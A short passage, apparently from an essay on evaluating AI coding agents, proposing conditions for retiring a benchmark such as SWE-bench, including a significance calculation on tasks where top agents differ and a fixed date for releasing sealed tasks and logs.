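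A whole benchmark needs conditions of its own. Reasonable conditions would be that the leading agents no longer differ on enough tasks to be separated, that an audit finds more than a stated share of faulty tasks, or that leak checks find solutions in the training data of most new models. The first is easy to calculate. The top two entries on SWE-bench Verified got different results on only 36 tasks, and each solved 18 of them. With so few differences, one agent would have to solve about 25 of the 36 for its lead to be significant, a lead of almost three percentage points.

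A fixed release date is a useful backstop because the owner can dispute whether a condition has been met. For a benchmark built from public repositories, 12 months is probably long enough, given how quickly SWE-bench Pro's scores rose. On that date, the owner would publish the sealed tasks and logs so that outsiders could check the scores.
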